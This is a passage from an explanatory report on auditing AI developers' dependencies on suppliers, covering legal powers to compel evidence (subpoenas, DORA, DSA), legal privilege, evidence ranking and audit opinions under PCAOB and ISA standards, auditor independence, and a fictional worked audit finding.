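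An auditor can't use any of this without being a party to a lawsuit. Courts usually issue *protective orders* that limit who may see sensitive evidence and how they may use it, but these orders don't normally stop the developer from showing the auditor its own documents. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the FTC sent its demands, so OpenAI will probably have a large collection of such documents soon.

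### Congressional subpoenas

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject Congress could legislate on, which clearly includes AI. They can ask a cloud provider about its contracts as easily as they can ask a developer. They don't consider themselves bound by confidentiality clauses or attorney-client privilege, though they often negotiate over both.

A committee can publish what it receives, so its findings are more likely than the FTC's to reach an auditor. However, members tend to ask about whatever is in the news, and they may question a witness for hours about a scandal without asking about minimum payments.

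Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majorities plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The majorities will have the votes to issue subpoenas, but enforcing them is harder. Defying a subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it may not want to help Democrats pursue companies that the president supports. The Senate can also ask a court to order compliance, but that often takes months.

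### Two European laws that reach further

Many financial firms in Europe depend on the same few cloud companies, and European supervisors can already examine those companies directly under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). The act, which has applied since January 2025, aims to stop a technology failure from bringing down banks, insurers and other financial firms.

In November 2025 the supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They can demand information and contracts from these companies, investigate them and inspect their premises. A supplier that doesn't cooperate faces a daily payment of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of T, the maximum is therefore about

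0.01 × (T / 365) × 182 ≈ 0.005 × T

or half a percent of a year's turnover. A supplier with a turnover of €40 billion could owe about €200 million.

Supervisors can recommend that a supplier fix a weakness, but they can't order it to, and the supplier may reject the recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms stop using the supplier. That remedy would suit AI safety poorly, because a developer that suddenly lost its compute might be unable to finish investigating a fault.

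If a financial firm buys technology for an important function, DORA also requires the contract to let the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator inspect the supplier. The example developer had to negotiate for its one inspection a year, whereas a bank using the same data centre would have much wider rights by law.

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The platform must give its auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer questions. If the auditor can't check something, the audit report must explain why. The platform must then publish the report, although it can remove confidential information.

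The DSA's audit rules don't give the auditor power over a platform's suppliers. The Commission, however, can demand information from any business that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement, and can fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover for not answering a formal decision. It can also question platforms about other companies' products. On 2 December 2026 it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

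| | AI Act rules on general-purpose models | DORA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the authority question a supplier directly? | No | Yes, if it is on the critical list | Yes, if it may know about a suspected infringement |
| Is there a yearly private audit? | No | No, but contracts must allow inspections | Yes |
| Could it help with the example developer's compute contract? | Only through the developer | No, unless it bears on risks to financial firms | No, unless a large platform is under investigation |

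### Secrets, legal privilege and foreign law

Trade secrets are rarely a valid reason to refuse an official demand, but they affect who can see the information handed over. If the example developer gives its compute contract to the European Commission, the cloud provider may have to help keep its own prices confidential. Under the 2026 regulation, the Commission can ask whoever a document came from to mark the secrets in it and justify each claim. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

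*Legal privilege* protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It probably protects the memo in which the developer's lawyers assess whether training on the archive was fair use. A contract doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer keeps a copy, so the developer can't withhold the archive licence on that ground.

An auditor should be cautious about asking to read that memo. In the United States, showing privileged advice to an outside auditor usually ends the protection, and the newspaper group could then demand the memo in a lawsuit. A safer option is for the lawyers to confirm the memo's date, its subject and the sources it covers. Sharing papers that lawyers prepared for a lawsuit is less risky. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that sharing such papers with an auditor hadn't ended their protection.

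Privilege also differs between countries. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court held that privilege doesn't protect a company's messages with its in-house lawyers in a competition investigation. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission might be able to demand messages that a New York judge could not.

Foreign suppliers are harder to compel. A US court needs jurisdiction over a company before it can order the company to hand over evidence. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign law against handing over the evidence doesn't automatically excuse the company from such an order. The judge must, however, weigh the other country's interests. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. If the example developer built version 4 on Moonshot's Kimi K3, a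 US judge might order Moonshot to hand over its training records, but Moonshot might still refuse because it considered obeying riskier.

European officials have similar trouble abroad. DORA allows inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. But it requires critical suppliers based outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary if they want to keep their financial customers.

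US courts can order people in the United States to give evidence for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this could include a European Commission competition case, but the trial court later refused AMD's request, partly because the Commission had said it didn't want the evidence. A developer that complained to the Commission about an American model supplier might try this route, but it would help to find out first whether the Commission wants the evidence.

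### Whether regulators need a power over AI suppliers

An AI version of DORA could let a regulator examine the few companies that rent out enough accelerators to train a frontier model. The regulator could demand their contracts, allocation logs and power records, and require them to answer an auditor's external confirmation requests. It might have a narrower power over data suppliers, to ask where a particular dataset came from and which terms still applied.

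The best argument for letting authorities compel evidence directly from suppliers is that developers can't always provide it. A developer may not have its cloud provider's power records, and an auditor who suspects a developer of hiding a training run shouldn't have to rely on the developer's copies of the logs. A single examination of a large cloud company could also show how it measures usage and what happens to stored weights when it suspends an account, and every customer's auditor could use the results.

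In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups argue that the EU should build the capacity to verify developers' declarations, including claims about compute use, because the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on them. The summary doesn't mention a power over suppliers, but verifying compute use without one would be difficult.

Suppliers would object that customers, auditors and several regulators already ask about the same buildings. That is a fair complaint, and an AI regulator should accept DORA examinations and existing audit reports where they cover the same controls. Security is a more serious worry, because a regulator holding contracts and power records from every large data centre would be a very attractive target for spies. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading most records at the supplier's premises and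 keeping only its conclusions.

There is little public evidence that a supplier's refusal has ever stopped a safety decision, though few people have looked for it. This uncertainty is a reason to gather information, for example through another FTC study that asks about pauses and withdrawals, before giving anyone the power to change contracts.

The case for compelling suppliers to provide evidence is weaker for data than for compute. A handful of large companies could supply most of the compute evidence, but training data comes from thousands of publishers, contractors and website owners, many of them small. Some are newspapers that investigate the government, and they would have good reason to resist officials looking through their files. For data, it would be better to put the duty to provide evidence on the developer, which could refuse to buy any data that lacks proper records.

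Lawmakers could take the same approach to compute by copying DORA's rule on contracts. A company training a model above 10²⁶ operations could then rent accelerators only under an agreement that lets its auditor and its regulator inspect the relevant records. A cloud provider could still turn the customer away, but it couldn't accept the contract and then refuse the inspections. The rule could reach foreign providers through their customers, so officials wouldn't have to enter buildings abroad. It wouldn't help with existing contracts that run into the 2030s unless the law gave both sides a deadline for amending them, and suppliers would probably ask for something in return.

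## Reaching and reporting a conclusion when evidence is incomplete

Most suppliers don't have to answer a developer's auditor, so an audit of dependencies will often end with some evidence missing. The auditor still has to tell readers what conclusions the remaining evidence supports. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades, and an AI auditor can borrow their standards, although it doesn't have to.

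The auditor first needs a definite claim to test. Suppose the example developer's chief executive signs this one: "No supplier can stop us from carrying out a safety decision, or make one much more expensive, except as our dependency register shows." The claim can be true even if the contracts are very restrictive, as long as the register lists the restrictions. The report should therefore describe the worst restrictions and say whether the claim is true.

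### Ranking the evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* gives general rules on the reliability of evidence. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside it, evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies. These rules suggest a rough ranking of evidence about suppliers. The examples concern whether the cloud provider can suspend the example developer's account.

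| Evidence, best first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The auditor reads the signed rental agreement and the later letter | Another document may change the terms |
| External confirmation | The provider writes to the auditor, listing its grounds for suspension | The person replying may be careless or biased |
| Another auditor's report | The provider's own auditor tested how staff suspend accounts | It may cover a different service or period |
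| The developer's records | An internal log shows a suspension in May | The developer could have changed or lost entries |
| The developer's statements | A manager says the provider would never do it | Nobody has checked |

Which evidence is stronger can depend on the question. For accelerator-hours, a log whose hash the developer sent to the auditor every day may be better evidence than a letter from an account manager who never looked up the figure.

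A contract that the developer emails to the auditor is slightly weaker evidence than one the auditor inspects directly, because someone could have edited the file. PCAOB (2025) describes a new rule for this situation, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The auditor has to learn how the company received and stored an electronic document from an outside party, and then test either whether the company changed it or whether the controls that should prevent changes work. An auditor of dependencies could watch staff download the contract from the electronic signing service, or ask the provider for the hash of its own copy.

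AS 1105 also says that asking a company's staff is never enough by itself to establish that a control works. Questioning more people doesn't help much, since ten managers may all be repeating what one lawyer told them.

When two sources disagree, the auditor shouldn't automatically believe the one higher in the table. If the contract requires 30 days' notice of a suspension but the log shows that the provider suspended the account within an hour in May, the log may be wrong, the provider may have broken the contract, or the contract may have an amendment the auditor hasn't seen.

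A supplier may also refuse to reply. PCAOB's *AS 2310* treats a refusal, or an answer given only by phone, as no response. The auditor then looks for other evidence. For contract terms, the standard suggests reading the signed contract and its amendments, comparing the terms with industry norms, and checking important points with other parties, such as banks. A bank that lent the example developer money may well have demanded a copy of the compute contract. If the other evidence settles the question, a financial auditor needn't report a limitation, according to PCAOB's *AI 23* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation"). An AI auditor should probably mention the refusal anyway, because the next customer may want to know how the supplier behaved.

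### What the four opinions would mean

Financial auditors give one of four opinions under the international standard ISA 705. The details below come from Ireland's version, *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which the Irish audit regulator, IAASA, revised in May. The choice of opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the effects could spread. An error is *material* if it is important enough to affect readers' decisions. It is *pervasive* if its effects aren't confined to specific parts of the accounts, could represent a substantial proportion of them, or concern disclosures fundamental to understanding them.

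| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | Example for the developer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ("unmodified") | There is enough evidence, and no material error | The register shows every important restriction |
| Qualified | An error or a gap in the evidence is material but not pervasive | The register is right except for one wrong deletion date, or except for one clause the auditor couldn't see |
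| Adverse | There is enough evidence, and the errors are material and pervasive | The register leaves out side letters that limit pausing, withdrawing and retraining |
| Disclaimer | Evidence is missing, and the possible effects are material and pervasive | The developer withheld the compute contract and every model licence |

An adverse opinion means the auditor has found the claim to be false, while a disclaimer means the auditor can't tell.

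For supplier agreements, a gap is material if the missing term could prevent a safety decision or make managers hesitate to take it. It is pervasive if it could affect most of the five decisions, or one that is far more important than the others. For example, if a partner might be able to keep selling a dangerous model after the developer withdrew it, few readers would care whether the deletion dates were correct.

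Who withheld the evidence also matters. When managers impose a limit, IAASA requires the auditor to ask them to remove it, then tell the board and look for other evidence. If the possible effects of the limit are still pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and lawful, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client itself significantly limits the audit. An auditor's resignation could leave a large developer in Illinois without the yearly audit it needs, which gives managers a reason to remove the limit.

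Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but under both standards an auditor who lacks evidence qualifies the opinion or disclaims one. Neither standard has the auditor assume the worst and report it as the conclusion. An adverse inference would give developers a stronger reason to cooperate. But it would be unfair to a developer that has done all it can when a supplier refuses access, and the auditor might publish something false. It seems better to report what evidence is missing and explain what the worst case would mean.

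Under IAASA's rules, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report, because the two would contradict each other. An auditor of dependencies who followed this rule might have to disclaim an opinion on the whole register, including an archive licence it had checked thoroughly. The developer could instead hire the auditor from the start to give five conclusions, one for each safety decision. That would be more useful to a reader who wants to know whether the developer could withdraw a model immediately. The engagement letter should then require the developer to publish all five conclusions or none, because it might be tempted to advertise only the good ones.

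### A finding for the example developer

The example developer's auditor finishes work on 1 March with three results. All the facts are fictional.

The rental agreement lets the cloud provider suspend an account "under its risk policy", which is confidential. The developer signed the agreement without reading the policy. The provider has refused to show it to anyone, saying attackers could use it to avoid detection.

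The licence terms for the newspaper archive are clear and match the register. The auditor has read the licence and its side letter, and the newspaper group has confirmed that there are no other agreements.

The third result concerns the *teacher model*, the model whose answers the developer trained on. The developer has removed the 300,000 answers it collected after the owner banned customers from training competing models, leaving 1.7 million. The owner has confirmed in writing that the developer may reuse these even if the developer's account closes. But another AI company now claims that the owner built the teacher model from that company's weights, under a licence that forbids using the model's answers to train other models. The owner says it trained the model from scratch. Comparing outputs revealed a resemblance but didn't settle the dispute. The teacher model's earliest saved versions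 probably could, but the owner won't show them.

AS 3105 distinguishes an uncertainty from a scope limitation. How a court would apply the other company's licence to the answers is an uncertainty, because nobody can know that yet. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if the evidence available today supports what the developer says about it. The saved versions already exist but the auditor couldn't get them, which is a scope limitation.

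The finding could read as follows:

- **Scope:** Whether the developer's claim of 1 March is correct for the cloud rental, the newspaper archive and the 1.7 million answers.
- **Evidence:** The auditor read the rental agreement, payment schedule, later letter, archive licence and side letter. The newspaper group and the teacher model's owner replied to the auditor directly. The auditor compared the teacher model's outputs with those of the alleged original and ten controls. It also restored the developer's logs and weights from a backup at a second company.
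- **Limitation:** The cloud provider refused on 12 February to disclose its suspension policy. The teacher model's owner refused on 19 February to show its earliest saved versions. The developer supported both requests in writing.
- **Safety decisions affected:** Pausing, because a suspension could take away the machines that staff need to investigate a fault. Retraining, because the developer may lose the right to use the answers.
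- **Conclusion:** Qualified. Except for the possible effects of the suspension policy on pausing and of the teacher model's origin on retraining, the claim is correct in all material respects.
- **Remedy:** Before renewing the rental, the developer should negotiate a list of grounds for suspension and continued access to machines during a safety investigation. It should ask the teacher model's owner to show the saved versions to a neutral expert. By 1 June it should train small models with and without the answers, to learn how much it would lose by giving them up.

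The conclusion follows AS 3105 by wording the exception in terms of the limitation's possible effects. "Except for the limitation on our work" would be unacceptable because readers couldn't learn from it what might be wrong. "Subject to" is also unacceptable under the standard because it is too weak.

To check that a qualified opinion is enough, the auditor can assume the worst about each gap. Under AS 2310, auditors similarly treat unconfirmed items as completely wrong and check whether the result would change. If the provider could suspend the account at any time for any reason, the developer would lose its machines but keep its logs and weights. If the teacher model were a copy, retraining would take longer and might produce a worse model. Neither case would affect the other three decisions.

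The backup test made a big difference to this result. Without a working backup, a suspension could also stop the developer from giving evidence to outsiders and from deleting data held on the provider's machines. Four of the five decisions would then be in doubt, and the auditor should probably disclaim. Some auditors might disclaim even with the backup, because they think pausing matters more than everything else. The standards leave that to the auditor's judgement.

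### How reports mislead readers

An auditor who writes "we reviewed the developer's key supplier agreements" doesn't tell readers which agreements those were or who chose them. It would be better to write, "We chose 40 contracts and read 38. The developer withheld one and couldn't find the other." Brundage and colleagues want every report to list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. Under AS 3105, the auditor must explain these omissions and can't leave the explanation to the client's notes.

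Reports can present a supplier's claim as a finding. "The cloud provider gives 30 days' notice before suspending an account" sounds like something the auditor checked. If the only source is a letter from the provider, the auditor should write that the provider stated this in a letter and that the contract doesn't require it.

Readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether the auditor saw the hidden text. The auditor may have read a contract's termination fee and hidden it from the public, which is often reasonable, or the developer may have hidden it from the auditor, which is a scope limitation. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone make biological weapons, says in its public reports when it had too little access to a model and whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. A report on supplier contracts should do the same.

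A report may become outdated when the parties change the contract it describes. Suppose an auditor wrote in October that the example developer could move five paused days to later in the rental, and the parties removed that right in November. A new report that relied on the October one would be wrong, even though nobody lied. The auditor should give the date and version of every document behind a finding, and ask the supplier to confirm that nothing has changed since.

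### Independence when the developer pays

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Making the fee independent of the result removes only the most direct pressure, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators also need developers to keep giving them access to new models, so even an evaluator that charges nothing may soften its criticism. They propose several safeguards, most of them from financial auditing. The drawbacks in the table come partly from their work and partly from judgement.

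| Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|
| No part of the fee depends on the result | Very little |
| A limit on how much of the auditor's income comes from one client | Shuts out small specialist firms |
| No consulting for a developer that the firm audits | Rules out some large firms with the staff to do the work |
| A waiting period before people move between developers and auditors | Shrinks an already small pool of experts |
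| No shares in the developer for lead auditors, and disclosure of everyone else's | Former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly |
| Someone other than the developer pays | Somebody has to collect the money, set the fees and choose the auditors |

In other fields, an audit firm can typically earn no more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees from one client. A firm doing an audit costing $1 million would then need yearly fees of at least $10 million under the 10% limit, or about $6.7 million under the 15% limit. Because there are few frontier developers to audit, Brundage and colleagues think AI auditing may need a higher limit. They also suggest letting recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

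Having someone other than the developer pay for audits would address the main problem most directly, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk, but they might care only about the losses they cover and not about whether the developer could afford a pause. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pool their money in a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. A pool weakens the link between an auditor and any one client, but all the money would still come from developers, so an independent committee should choose the auditors.

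None of this is ready for the example developer's next audit. For now, the developer could have its board choose the auditor, sign a three-year contract and give up the right to end it because of a finding. This would also make a bad auditor harder to remove.

### When a supplier is also an investor

Under AS 2310, auditors should consider anything they know about a confirming party's bias before relying on its answers. If a cloud provider owns part of the developer, its bias may vary by question. A provider that is owed money has little reason to understate the minimum payment, but as a shareholder it might play down its power to suspend the developer's account.

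The auditor should ask a supplier that has invested in the developer for documents and original logs, and rely less on the supplier's descriptions of them. It can send the request to the supplier's billing or legal department instead of the team that manages the investment. It should look for another source, such as a lender, for the most important terms. These steps take longer, and the supplier may agree to write a letter but refuse to hand over logs. Any director whom the supplier appointed to the developer's board should take no part in choosing the auditor. The report should state the size of the supplier's stake so that readers can decide how much weight to give its answers.

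### Events that should reopen the audit

Gomez and colleagues estimate that conclusions about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, followed by those about the systems around it, and then those about governance. Supplier contracts don't fit this pattern, because a conclusion about a contract can stay correct for a year and then suddenly become wrong when the contract expires or someone signs an amendment. A yearly audit would miss such a change for months, so the report should name the events that reopen the conclusion.

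| Event | What the auditor should check again |
|---|---|
| An important contract expires, or either side gives notice to end it | Rights that end, duties that begin, and whether a substitute is ready |
| Someone buys the developer or a major supplier | Rights to cancel, licence limits based on size, and new conflicts of interest |
| The developer adopts a new base model, teacher model or outside safeguard | The licence, the model's origin, and which safety tests to repeat |
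| A compute amendment changes payments, dates, permitted uses or suspension rights | The cost of a 14-day pause |
| A supplier invests in the developer | Any finding that relies on that supplier's word |
| A supplier suffers a breach, or someone claims to own the data or model | Hashes, sources and the right to retrain |
| The developer actually pauses, withdraws a model or retrains | Whether events matched the report |

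A change in price is a poor test of whether a compute amendment matters. Suppose an amendment leaves the example developer's price at $2.50 an hour but bans safety tests on machines it isn't using for training. A 14-day pause would then cost $100.8 million instead of $67.2 million if the developer had no other use for the machines.

After a change, the auditor can limit new work to the affected rows of the register and the safety decisions that depend on them. A register with 2,000 rows changes every week, so reopening everything each time would be a mistake. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes, and note that there is no agreement on what counts as a material change in AI.

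Some conclusions should expire automatically. The example developer's report of 1 March should say that its conclusion on the archive holds only until the licence ends on 31 March. The engagement letter could give the developer ten working days to tell the auditor about other events that could invalidate a conclusion, and let the auditor announce publicly that a conclusion no longer holds. Without that permission, the auditor might have to keep quiet under confidentiality terms while the developer kept quoting the old report.

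Changes can also occur while the auditor is writing the report. If the developer signed a compute amendment on 10 March and the report was due on 15 March, the auditor could extend all its checks to 10 March and give the report that date. Under AS 3105, a financial auditor can also keep the original date and add a second one that covers only the new event. An auditor of dependencies could do the same, but would still have to read the amendment before publishing.
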